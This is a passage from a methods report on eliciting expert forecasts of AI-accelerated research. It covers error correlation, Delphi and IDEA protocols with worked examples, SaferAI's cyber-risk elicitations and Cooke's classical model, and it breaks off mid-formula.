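This matters for forecasts of acceleration because a few very high answers can pull up the average. In the earlier example of three experts who expected research to go 1.2, 1.5 and 6 times faster, two were below the average of 2.9. Discussion will probably lower the average, which would make it more accurate if the true figure is 1.5 but less accurate if it is 5, and the organiser will not know which for years.

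Researchers disagree about how far this favours equal influence. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, considers the degree to which influence is concentrated in a few people the most important network property for a crowd's accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that no arrangement was best for every question. Concentrated influence did better when some of the first estimates were extremely high, because those distort a simple average. In the Zurich experiment, for example, the average estimate of Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the median was 130 and the true figure was 184. An organiser can avoid much of this distortion by using the median, without letting anyone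 dominate the discussion.

All of these experiments used questions with checkable answers, and most of the participants were strangers. AI experts often know each other's reputations, and they get little feedback that would make the accurate ones more confident. The safest design for AI experts is several small groups, with equal speaking time and private estimates at the end. Navajas and colleagues found that averaging people from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of people from fewer groups, since members of one group tend to pick up the same mistakes.

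### Why a large panel can share one mistake

Experts can also share errors before they meet. In the formula from the section on choosing a panel, σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), the ρσ² term comes from shared errors, which averaging doesn't reduce. The rest comes from individual errors and shrinks towards zero as the panel grows.

A panel of *n* people is therefore equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. The table shows this number for different panels.

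| Correlation of errors | 5 panellists | 20 panellists | 100 panellists | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Recruiting people from separate networks raises the limit. Suppose there are two professional networks, and two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5 if they belong to the same network and zero if they don't. The average of ten forecasts from one network has a variance of 0.55σ². With five forecasts from each network, the variance falls to 0.3σ².

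AI experts can make the same errors for many reasons. Their social circles overlap, as described earlier, colleagues at one company see the same internal results, and many experts start from METR's time horizons. If those time horizons are systematically off by a factor of up to 2.3, which ErnestScribbler considered plausible, everyone who extrapolates from them will err in the same direction, even if they have never spoken to each other.

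Nobody can yet measure ρ for forecasts of a threefold acceleration, because that requires knowing the forecasts' errors. Similar forecasts do not prove that ρ is high, because experts who all say 60% may share a mistake or may all have read the evidence correctly.

### How to tell groupthink from agreement on good evidence

If most of a panel comes to expect rapid acceleration, critics may blame groupthink, while the panellists may say they all looked at the same data. The agreement is consistent with both explanations. A wrong forecast would also be consistent with both, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five.

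To show groupthink in Janis's sense, a critic would need records of nearly the whole pattern: a cohesive group under stress, members suppressing doubts, and a decision made without looking at risks or alternatives. Showing one of the narrower effects takes much less evidence, and an organiser can plan for that.

One check is to collect private estimates after the discussion and compare them with what people said during it. A large gap suggests deference, as in Leana's experiment. Delphi keeps answers anonymous partly to prevent such deference. A second check is to have panellists list the relevant facts they know before the meeting starts, and then count how many of those facts came up. If several insiders listed failed projects and nobody mentioned any in the discussion, the group's agreement rests on less evidence than its members had.

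The organiser can also give the same evidence to two or three separate groups and choose the first speaker in each at random. If members agree within each group but the groups reach very different numbers, the discussion probably produced much of the agreement. If all the groups reach similar numbers, conformity within each group is a less likely explanation, although the groups may still share an error from the evidence. To look for such an error, the organiser can ask everyone what they would forecast if METR's time horizons turned out to be weak evidence about real research. If everyone's probability falls sharply, for example from 60% to 15%, the panel's agreement depends heavily on that one source, though a drop that large does not necessarily mean that someone reasoned badly.

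In FRI's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI after months of exchanging arguments, which suggests there was little pressure to conform between the two groups. Members of each group may still have conformed to one another, because each group first discussed the questions separately. In the later debate covered in the section on adversarial collaboration, FRI found that forecasters would find it informative to see their peers change their minds. How informative this should be depends on why the peers changed their minds. If five sceptics at one company change their minds after reading the same internal report, an outsider should count this as roughly one piece of evidence rather than five.

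## Delphi: anonymous rounds with feedback

In a Delphi study, each panellist answers a questionnaire alone, reads a summary of everyone's answers, and then answers again. The panellists never meet, so that they can share what they know without the deference and conformity that discussion can bring.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at RAND, a California research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969) explains the purpose of most of its four features. Panellists stay anonymous, so forceful members have less influence. They answer in repeated rounds, so they can change their minds without backing down in public. The organiser controls the feedback between rounds, which keeps out talk that serves people's own interests more than the problem. Finally, the result is a statistical summary, such as the median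 of the last answers, so every answer counts and nobody has to agree. i2Insights' *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (2026) calls this "aggregation, rather than forced agreement".

### Running a study on acceleration

Suppose an organiser wants 15 experts' probabilities of a threefold acceleration. Before anyone answers, the organiser writes down the number of rounds, what panellists will see between rounds, and what result, if any, will count as agreement. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* compares this to scientists fixing their hypotheses and acceptable error rates before collecting data.

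In the first round, each panellist gives a probability and the reasons for it. Traditionally, this round also includes open questions, so that the organiser's views don't limit the answers. Here the organiser could ask what is most likely to speed up or slow down AI research before offering a list of factors such as chips, data and research taste.

The organiser then calculates the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. The organiser also groups similar reasons and removes identifying details. A remark about the queue for chips at one company could reveal who wrote it, and *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* warns that experts may still defer to authority in an anonymous panel if they can see one another's institutions. But an insider's access to evidence is also relevant, and a label such as "based partly on unpublished results" would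 disclose it without naming the employer.

In the second round, panellists see their own first answer, the summary and the reasons, then answer again. Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) describes an early design with four questionnaires, in which only people whose answers fell outside the middle half had to defend or revise them. This saves time but puts all the pressure on dissenters. It is fairer to ask everyone for reasons, including those who agree with the median.

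Two or three rounds are usually enough, according to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, and more people drop out as the rounds go on. Dalkey (1968) found in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that most of the convergence happens between the first two rounds. Over 70% of Delphi studies fix the number of rounds instead of waiting for consensus. This makes sense because, according to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, tired participants may otherwise agree just to end the study.

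The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi suits forecasts well because it fixes the number of rounds, needs no definition of consensus and averages the final answers. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which three melanoma specialists used it to estimate how often the cancer spreads in certain ways. They gave probability distributions, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and revised their distributions once. A panel on acceleration could follow the same plan.

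### How accurate Delphi groups have been

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the first published Delphi experiment, in which a panel answered a series of questionnaires. The seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. Nobody ever learned the right number, so the experiment showed that the estimates converged but not whether they were accurate.

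Dalkey's 1968 experiments used questions with known answers, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The participants, mostly students, worked in groups of 11 to 30 and saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers between rounds. Across 220 questions, the group's median became more accurate on 89, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so when it changed, it improved 64% of the time. But accuracy improved much less than the spread of answers narrowed, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much.

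The improvement was greatest when 30 people gave 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles instead of a single number. The median improved on ten of the 20 questions and worsened on one. There was no control group, but quantiles are useful for other reasons, so an organiser loses little by asking for them.

Dalkey's evidence against face-to-face discussion is weaker, because Delphi groups beat discussion groups on 13 of 20 questions, which could easily be chance. In a separate study by Campbell, graduate students forecast 16 economic indices, and the Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and less accurate on two. The other groups could use any method they liked, so the result does not show which part of Delphi helped. By contrast, *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) found that people made more accurate estimates after discussing factual questions online.

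The broadest comparison comes from Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*.

| Delphi compared with | Studies Delphi won | Studies Delphi lost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statistical combination of separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

These counts favour Delphi, but Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured methods. They also objected that most experiments used a simplified laboratory version with little control over the participants' expertise or the type of feedback. They thought a well-designed study with real experts might do better.

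Counting wins also doesn't show the size of the benefit. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes an experiment by Sniezek in which Delphi reduced error by only 2.3%, compared with 11.6% for the groups' best members. An organiser who could identify the best members in advance would gain more from relying on them than from running another round, which is the idea behind Cooke's classical model.

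RAND itself published a much harsher critique, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which called the conventional method "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and recommended replacing it with better-tested questionnaires. The later studies make that judgment hard to accept in full, though they do not resolve Sackman's doubts about how Delphi studies choose and use experts.

### Medians, individual answers or reasons

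A median alone gives panellists no reason to move towards it. Written reasons should help them judge whether to move, but in Dalkey's controlled experiment, a group that read a summary of reasons before its third round did not become more accurate than the group without them. Students guessing the number of telephones in Africa probably had few useful facts to exchange. An engineer who knows why an automated project failed has much more to share, so the result is weak grounds for leaving reasons out of an AI panel.

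Showing people every estimate seems to improve accuracy about as much as showing them only the average (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021, *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*). But when a panel is divided, the organiser should show the whole distribution, because a median of 14% doesn't show whether most people are near 14% or nobody is.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tested how many reasons people can use. Their 252 participants answered ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, then read between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, two-thirds of them opposed to their own. The number of answers affected how often people changed their minds but not how much their accuracy improved. The other answers came from earlier participants, so the experiment needed fewer people than one with live groups. Bolger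 and colleagues calculated that comparing live groups of five with live groups of nine would take 840 people, and studies of Delphi's design have rarely been close to that size.

### Why accurate people might change their answers less

Exchanging estimates improves a group's average when the more accurate people change their estimates less than the others do. Suppose the truth is 10, and two people estimate 12 and 30, for an average of 21. If the less accurate person moves halfway to the average, to 25.5, the new average is 18.75. If the more accurate person moves halfway instead, to 16.5, the average rises to 23.25. Accurate people may change their estimates less because they know more, or because they can tell that they know more.

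In several datasets, people whose first answers were more accurate revised them less. Dalkey found that "holdouts", who kept their first answer, had been more accurate than "swingers", who changed it. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* reports that clinicians whose diagnostic assessments were less accurate revised them more after seeing their colleagues' answers. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) developed a way to identify people who resist influence, to make better group estimates from their answers.

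However, Dalkey's data suggest a different explanation. Whether people changed their answers depended mostly on how far they were from the group's median, and much less on how far they were from the truth. Someone close to the median has little reason to change their answer. If the median is roughly right, the people near it will be accurate and will tend to keep their answers, even if none of them knows they are right.

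The second explanation would be a problem for forecasts of AI progress, where most past errors were in the same direction. Benjamin Todd's FrontierMath forecast was far too low, but most of the LEAP panel's forecasts were even lower. Feedback in a Delphi study would have pulled his forecast down towards those of less accurate forecasters.

Confidence is also an unreliable guide to who should keep their answer. In the experiment by Bolger and colleagues, more confident people were no less likely to change their answers. Bolger and Wright add in *Improving the Delphi process* that panellists may treat another person's confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor indicator of expertise.

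### Six experts before and after feedback

Suppose six experts estimate the probability of a threefold acceleration at 2%, 5%, 8%, 20%, 45% and 70%. After seeing the group's answers, they change their estimates to 4%, 8%, 10%, 18%, 30% and 45%. The squared error of a forecast *p* is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between highest and lowest | 68 points | 41 points |
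| Median | 14% | 14% |
| Mean | 25% | 19% |
| Squared error of the mean if acceleration happens | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Squared error of the mean if it does not | 0.063 | 0.037 |

The panel's mean fell from 25% to 19% in the second round. That is an improvement if the acceleration does not happen, but if it does, the group has moved the wrong way even though its members now agree more. Before the outcome is known, the change is an improvement on average only if the true probability is below about 22%, halfway between the two means. The panel cannot tell whether it is, because that probability is what it was trying to estimate.

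The fall in the mean does not show that the sceptics had better arguments. The expert at 2% doubled their forecast, which raised the mean by a third of a percentage point. The expert at 70% came down 25 points, which lowered it by more than four. The median stayed at 14%, because the two middle forecasts moved towards each other by the same amount. One organiser could report that the experts had become more sceptical and another that nothing had changed. (The section on combining and reporting a split panel compares the mean with other summaries.)

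If the acceleration happens, the average squared error of the six individual forecasts rises from 0.62 to 0.67, a slightly smaller increase than the mean's. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) proves that whenever opinions become more similar, individuals' average accuracy changes more favourably than the group's. In the data it analyses, individuals nearly always improved, even when their group got worse. A Delphi study may therefore leave panellists with better forecasts of their own and the organiser with a worse group forecast.

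Agreement before any feedback is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' forecasts with outcomes and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. To find out whether the six experts learned anything, an organiser has to read their reasons. The expert who went from 70% to 45% may have done so after learning how long experiments wait for chips, or may have written only "I was far above the others", which shows a move towards the median rather than a response to new evidence.

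### How Delphi studies go wrong

**Drift to the middle** shows up as large changes in forecasts without new reasons for them. The organiser can test for it by showing everyone the reasons and showing a randomly chosen half of the panel the median as well. If that half converges much more, seeing the median probably caused the difference, although a panel of 15 could reveal only a large effect. Dalkey suggested milder feedback that tells people only their position in the group, for example that their forecast is higher than 80% of the others. This lets them know that their forecast is unusual without giving them an exact number to copy.

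**Dropouts** can produce agreement without anyone changing their mind. If the experts at 45% and 70% left after the first round and the other four repeated their answers, the mean would fall from 25% to about 9% and the gap from 68 points to 18. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave. The protocol in *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* includes two useful precautions: inviting panellists to the second round even if they missed the first, and comparing the answers of people who leave with those of people who stay. An organiser should also report the first-round result for only those who finished, so that readers can distinguish changes in experts' forecasts from the effect of dropouts.

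**Vague questions** are harder to notice once the numbers have converged. Two experts may both end at 30% even though one is forecasting faster benchmark progress and the other faster growth in effective compute. The organiser can usually see this in the reasons from the first round. If those reasons describe different events, the organiser should rewrite the question and start again, because a second round would only average answers to two different questions.

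Finally, an organiser who **defines consensus after seeing the answers** can nearly always find it. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* compares earlier reviews. In one, 89% of studies had defined consensus in advance, but in three others only 43% to 47% had. In one of the reviews, the share of panellists who had to agree ranged from 20% to 100%. Suppose the organiser of the six-person panel counts everyone within ten points of the median as agreeing. After the second round, four of the six (67%) agree, which is consensus if the threshold is 60% but not if it is 80%.

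The Delphi study *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* takes a better approach. It set a threshold of 85% agreement in advance and reports the statements that missed it as areas of divergence instead of dropping them.

### Looking for the strongest disagreement

An ordinary Delphi study can reduce disagreements about facts that panellists are free to share. It can also reduce disagreements about meanings, provided the organiser acts on the reasons panellists give. It is much less useful for disagreements about causal models and starting assumptions. A panellist can't question another's model directly, and may move towards the median without accepting anyone's argument.

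A policy Delphi, sometimes called a dissensus Delphi, keeps the anonymous rounds but does not seek agreement. According to *The Delphi Technique*, its purpose is to produce the strongest possible opposing views on an issue. PH Schwäbisch Gmünd's *Delphi variants* describes it as a way of mapping dissent, usually for policymakers.

In the first round on acceleration, the organiser could ask each expert for the best argument on each side. In the second, everyone would rate each argument for how likely it is to be true and how much it would matter if it were. In the third, they would answer the strongest argument against their own view. Suppose the experts at 2% and 70% both think AI will soon write almost all research code, but only the expert at 2% thinks a shortage of chips would then hold research back. The organiser has found the causal step they disagree on, which a median of 14% would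 not show.

An argument with one supporter can take up as much space in the Delphi results as an argument with ten, so readers may think the panel is more evenly divided than it is. The organiser should publish the number of supporters next to each argument, along with each panellist's probability from before and after the exercise.

### Delphi studies of AI in 2025 and 2026

No published Delphi study appears to have asked experts about recursive self-improvement, or about how much automated AI research will speed up progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues, which covered 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on AI's future. Their subjects included health care, manufacturing and general AI capabilities. The closest work on automated AI research uses surveys and interviews. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating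 AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions one example, in which Leibowich and colleagues asked five researchers what would limit progress if AI did all AI research.

Some recent studies have used AI to run the method or to replace the experts. Calleo and Pilla's Real-Time AI Delphi (2025) uses generative models to help a panel move towards consensus, which might shorten studies and reduce dropouts. Using AI this way might also pull forecasts further towards the middle if the model's summaries play down unusual views.

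*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used text from language models in place of expert comments to study the future of generative AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 virtual experts, each a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini told to play one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a technology futurist. A role changes what a model emphasises but gives it no experience of running experiments at an AI company. The copies also have the same training, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, the 50 virtual experts would be about as informative as two independent forecasters.

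An organiser could still use such a panel to test the questionnaire, looking for questions that the copies interpret differently and fixing the wording before sending it to experts.

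## The IDEA protocol: private estimate, discussion, second private estimate

A Delphi panellist who misreads a question may never find out, because the panellists cannot talk to one another. In the IDEA protocol, experts still give their estimates privately, but they talk between the first estimate and the second. They use the discussion to clarify what the question means and to share evidence, and they do not have to agree at the end.

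### The four steps and the people who run them

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and the evidence, then privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. For a probability, this means a lowest, a highest and a best value.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers show everyone the group's answers and comments without names. The experts then talk, in a meeting or online, about what the question means, what evidence they have and how they could be wrong.
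3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second private answer, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second answers with a formula, usually a simple average.

Open discussion reduces anonymity, since people often reveal their number when they defend it. The protocol's developers accept this because the second answer stays anonymous, so nobody has to back down in front of the others. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues mention a Delphi study that had long delays, possibly because the experts could not ask each other or the facilitator what the questions meant.

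In their 2021 review of elicitation methods, Hanea and colleagues list four roles on the organising side. A decision-maker needs the forecast, an analyst designs the study and works out the results, and a facilitator runs the discussion. At least one specialist helps write the questions but does not answer them. One person can fill several roles, but the analyst and the facilitator should preferably have no stake in the outcome. For a forecast of automated AI research, that rules out employees of AI companies and probably people who campaign for a pause.

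Before the discussion, the facilitator reads the first answers and looks for experts who seem to have interpreted the question differently. During the discussion, the facilitator asks the people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning, presses everyone to consider contrary evidence, and rewords the question if it turns out to be ambiguous. Facilitators should keep their own forecasts private throughout.

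The 2021 review recommends four to ten experts. One unusual answer can distort the average in a smaller group, and each extra person beyond 12 adds very little. A panel of 12 to 20 should therefore split into two or three groups. The process takes about five weeks by email, though a two-day workshop can be enough.

### Evidence from an intelligence forecasting tournament

The developers refined IDEA in a tournament that began in 2011 and was run by IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence services. Over four years, 150 people in groups of about ten answered questions from a set of 155, most of which resolved within 12 months. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013.

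Hanea and colleagues found that most participants' forecasts became more accurate after the discussion. Participants also gave narrower ranges, but this does not show that they had learned anything, because among the 53 people who answered at least 20 questions, those with narrower ranges were not significantly more accurate.

People who commented more, and who shared and read more background material, made better forecasts. The developers treat this as evidence that discussion helps, although diligent people may simply be better forecasters. They also had no control group that answered twice without talking, so some of the improvement between the first and second estimates may come from reconsidering the question. The experiment by Navajas and colleagues suggests that reconsidering explains only a little of it.

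The tournament also tested whether past accuracy predicts future accuracy. From the third year, the developers put the previous year's best forecasters in a separate group, without telling them. This group did better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 2013–14 the developers also weighted its members' forecasts with Cooke's method, which improved the results slightly, but again not significantly. Everyone in the group was already a strong forecaster, so weighting could make little difference.

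### The Great Barrier Reef study

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed test, in which participants answered questions about 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef that scientists would measure within months. The researchers invited 305 people by email and randomly split the 76 who gave first answers into eight groups of nine or ten. Each group saw a graph of its members' answers and discussed them for about ten days through a facilitator, who circulated their comments daily. Fifty-eight people stayed for the second round. The researchers could score only 13 questions because the agency that counted stranded turtles changed its methods during the study.

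For one question, participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would count per two-minute tow at Rib Reef. One participant had entered 60 by mistake, noticed during the discussion, and changed it to 0.6. Another lowered their estimate to 4 after realising that they had the reef's location wrong. The true figure was 0.14. The facilitator also had to clarify two other questions that turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording.

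The table compares the median results from the two rounds. The error score measures how far best estimates were from the truth, and zero is perfect.

| | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error score, individuals | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error score, groups | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Groups' 80% ranges that contained the truth | 69% | 77% |
| Width of groups' ranges, as a share of the widest span of answers | 0.20 | 0.20 |

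Averaging improved accuracy more than discussion did. It lowered the error from 0.042 for a typical individual to 0.031 for a typical group before anyone had talked, and the second round lowered it by only another 0.004. The groups' ranges also improved, containing the correct answer on about one more question out of 13.

When individuals changed a best estimate in the second round, they moved closer to the truth 67% of the time, but changes in the groups' averages were improvements only 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Two of the eight groups became less accurate. The combined estimate of all 58 people was no better than that of a typical group of five to nine.

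Participants showed little sign of groupthink. They typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates, so sticking to a first answer was a bigger problem than giving in to the group. Like the tournament, the study had no control group.

The study also found that the usual way of choosing experts is unreliable. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate participants.

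In its final step, the reef study averaged everyone's lower limits and everyone's upper limits. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, a later analysis of the same data by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, converted the ranges to 90% intervals and found that group ranges made this way contained the truth only 77% of the time. Averaging the experts' whole probability distributions raised this to 85%.

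For example, suppose one expert expects AI to make research 1 to 1.5 times as fast, and another expects 4 to 6 times. Averaging their limits gives a range of 2.5 to 3.75, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their distributions keeps both possibilities. Adding Cooke's weights made the combined forecasts more informative, with about the same statistical accuracy.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* applies IDEA to a subject closer to AI research than starfish counts. IDEA groups judged whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. IDEA's developers report in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that the protocol has helped people make accurate predictions of this kind.

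### A session on threefold acceleration

Suppose an organiser asks a panel of eight, "If AI systems match human researchers by the end of 2028, what is the probability of a threefold acceleration before 2032?" "Threefold acceleration" has the same meaning as in the pilot by METR and FRI. The forecasts below are invented.

In the first round, Ines answers 55%, Marek 12% and Ruth 10%. The facilitator opens the discussion by asking each of them to describe an AI system that has matched human researchers. Ines and Marek turn out to have been forecasting different things. Ines describes a system that runs a company's whole research programme and decides what to study, while Marek describes one that beats people at engineering tasks that take a day.

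After some debate, the panel settles on a new wording: AI systems can complete open-ended, month-long research projects at least as well as a typical researcher at a leading AI company. This describes less capability than Ines had imagined and more than Marek had.

Ruth understood the phrase this way from the start, but she has a different objection. She thinks 60% of the time needed for progress is spent waiting for experiments to run, so even if AI did everything else instantly, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). Ines replies that better researchers would learn as much from fewer experiments. Neither has evidence that convinces the other.

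| Expert | First answer | Second answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 55% | 40% | The new wording describes less capable AI |
| Marek | 12% | 30% | The new wording describes more capable AI |
| Ruth | 10% | 10% | Chips would still limit experiments |

The gap between Ines and Marek has shrunk from 43 percentage points to 10. But the average of the three forecasts has barely moved, from about 26% to 27%, so a reader who saw only the average would think the discussion had had no effect.

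The organiser can check whether the wording explains Marek's change. A new definition should change the forecast that depends on it, but not Marek's overall probability of acceleration. Suppose Marek first gave AI an 80% chance of matching researchers under the easier definition, with a 12% chance of acceleration if it did and 2% if it did not. The overall probability was 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2%, or 10%. Under the new definition, Marek gives AI a 30% chance of matching researchers, with a 30% chance of acceleration if it does and 1.4% if it does not. The overall probability is still 10%. If it had risen to 20%, something other than the wording must have changed Marek's mind, such as a good argument or seeing Ines's 55%.

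Ruth kept her answer because she and Ines disagree about a causal model. The facilitator should not press her to change it. It is more useful to record the two points they disagree on, which are how much research time is spent waiting for experiments and whether better researchers would need fewer experiments.

IDEA therefore works well when experts disagree about meanings or about facts they are free to share. It can locate a disagreement about causal models but usually cannot resolve it. It helps even less with differences in starting assumptions, although the discussion may make them explicit.

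### SaferAI's studies of cyber risk

The uses of IDEA most similar to forecasting automated AI research are two studies by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks. Both collected estimates of how much language models would help cybercriminals.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran the first as a two-hour online workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They showed experts five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware. The organisers told them the chance without AI was 25%. Their estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

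Eleven of the 20 people invited accepted, but only seven answered every question, and the organisers discarded two of the seven sets of answers because the experts had misread what they were asked. The discussion had not revealed the misreading, although that is one of its main purposes. Experts also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a task reliably or only once.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solved hard challenges would help them a great deal. The other thought the model would help only a little, because the challenges were tidy, isolated puzzles and real malware development is messy. Sceptics make much the same argument about applying METR's time horizons to real research. If SaferAI had run only one group, it could easily have mistaken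 that group's agreement for the view of experts in general.

The published answers also show that a changed estimate is hard to interpret when the expert doesn't explain it. On the first task, four experts in one group began between 27% and 35% and ended at 28% or 29%. In the other group, one expert dropped from 75% to 30%, while the two colleagues listed both ended at 25.5%. That expert gave no written reason, and may have corrected a misunderstanding or just conformed to the group.

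SaferAI allowed far more time in its second study. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. The nine made their estimates in their own time, before and after an online workshop that superforecasters facilitated. The model of a ransomware attack had ten parts, each with five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave up to 50 estimates per round.

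The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they would do, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the assumed AI became more capable. A panel on automated research should expect similar disagreement when it forecasts how many times faster research will be with AI systems far more capable than today's. SaferAI advised against using its exact numbers for decisions. Nobody has compared the forecasts with real outcomes, so neither study shows whether IDEA made them more accurate.

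SaferAI also gave the questions to five experts simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of how much AI would increase the quantities were often much lower, and they expressed less uncertainty. In early tests, a second round did not significantly improve their estimates, perhaps because copies of one model have little new information to exchange. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses both SaferAI studies as human baselines for testing language models as panellists. Using models is appealing partly because it is faster, since a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months.

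A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected to the whole approach, guessing that experts would do better if organisers described what a model could do and asked directly for the yearly risk, instead of asking about each step of an attack. The same doubt applies to forecasts of acceleration. An organiser could test it by asking half the panel for the overall probability first and the other half for the steps first, then comparing the results.

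### How a session can fail

A dominant speaker can still sway the group, because a private second estimate removes the pressure to agree in public but doesn't make a confident person less persuasive. Reputation is a poor guide to whom to believe. In the reef study, participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet the men's 80% ranges contained the truth only 61% of the time, and the women's 81%. To limit a dominant speaker's influence, the facilitator can give everyone equal time or hold the discussion in writing.

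A facilitator can steer a panel in ways that are hard to notice. Asking only the optimists to justify their numbers, for example, will push the panel's forecast down even if the facilitator never states an opinion. In a 2021 review, Hanea and colleagues found no study of how much facilitators influence a group in this kind of work. Until there is one, an organiser can use a different facilitator for each group and publish the questions each facilitator asked.

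**Too little time** leaves people reacting to numbers instead of evidence. In SaferAI's workshop, experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each task and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. METR's reports on AI research take much longer than that to read. It is better to send out the evidence two weeks ahead and discuss four questions properly than to rush through 15. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests shortening the list by leaving out quantities that AI is unlikely to change much.

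**Limits on disclosure** are the most serious problem for a panel on automated AI research. Company staff often have to withhold information, and IDEA's developers say it is not yet known whether discussion helps when members have reasons to do so. As the section on choosing the panel suggests, insiders can argue from public evidence during the discussion and use their private information only in a separate forecast.

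An employee who talks freely about coding tools but refuses to discuss automated experiments gives the panel a hint and perhaps breaks a confidentiality agreement. Insiders and the facilitator should therefore agree before the session on a list of closed topics broad enough that the others can't infer anything from a refusal to answer.

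## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

Delphi and the IDEA protocol usually end with a median or a simple average, so an expert whose ranges rarely contain the truth counts as much as one whose ranges usually do. Cooke's classical model gives more weight in the final forecast to experts who do better on seed questions, which have answers the organiser can check. These questions come from the experts' own field and use the same format as the real ones.

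Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the late 1980s. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes the model's use on nuclear safety, foodborne disease, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It also analyses 49 studies carried out since 2006, none of them about AI.

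### How the organiser calculates the weights

*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* describes the calculation. For each quantity, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest.

Statistical accuracy, Cooke's version of calibration, compares these expected shares with what happened. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *pᵢ* the expected share of answers in bin *i* and *sᵢ* the actual share, the organiser calculates

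*D* = 2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

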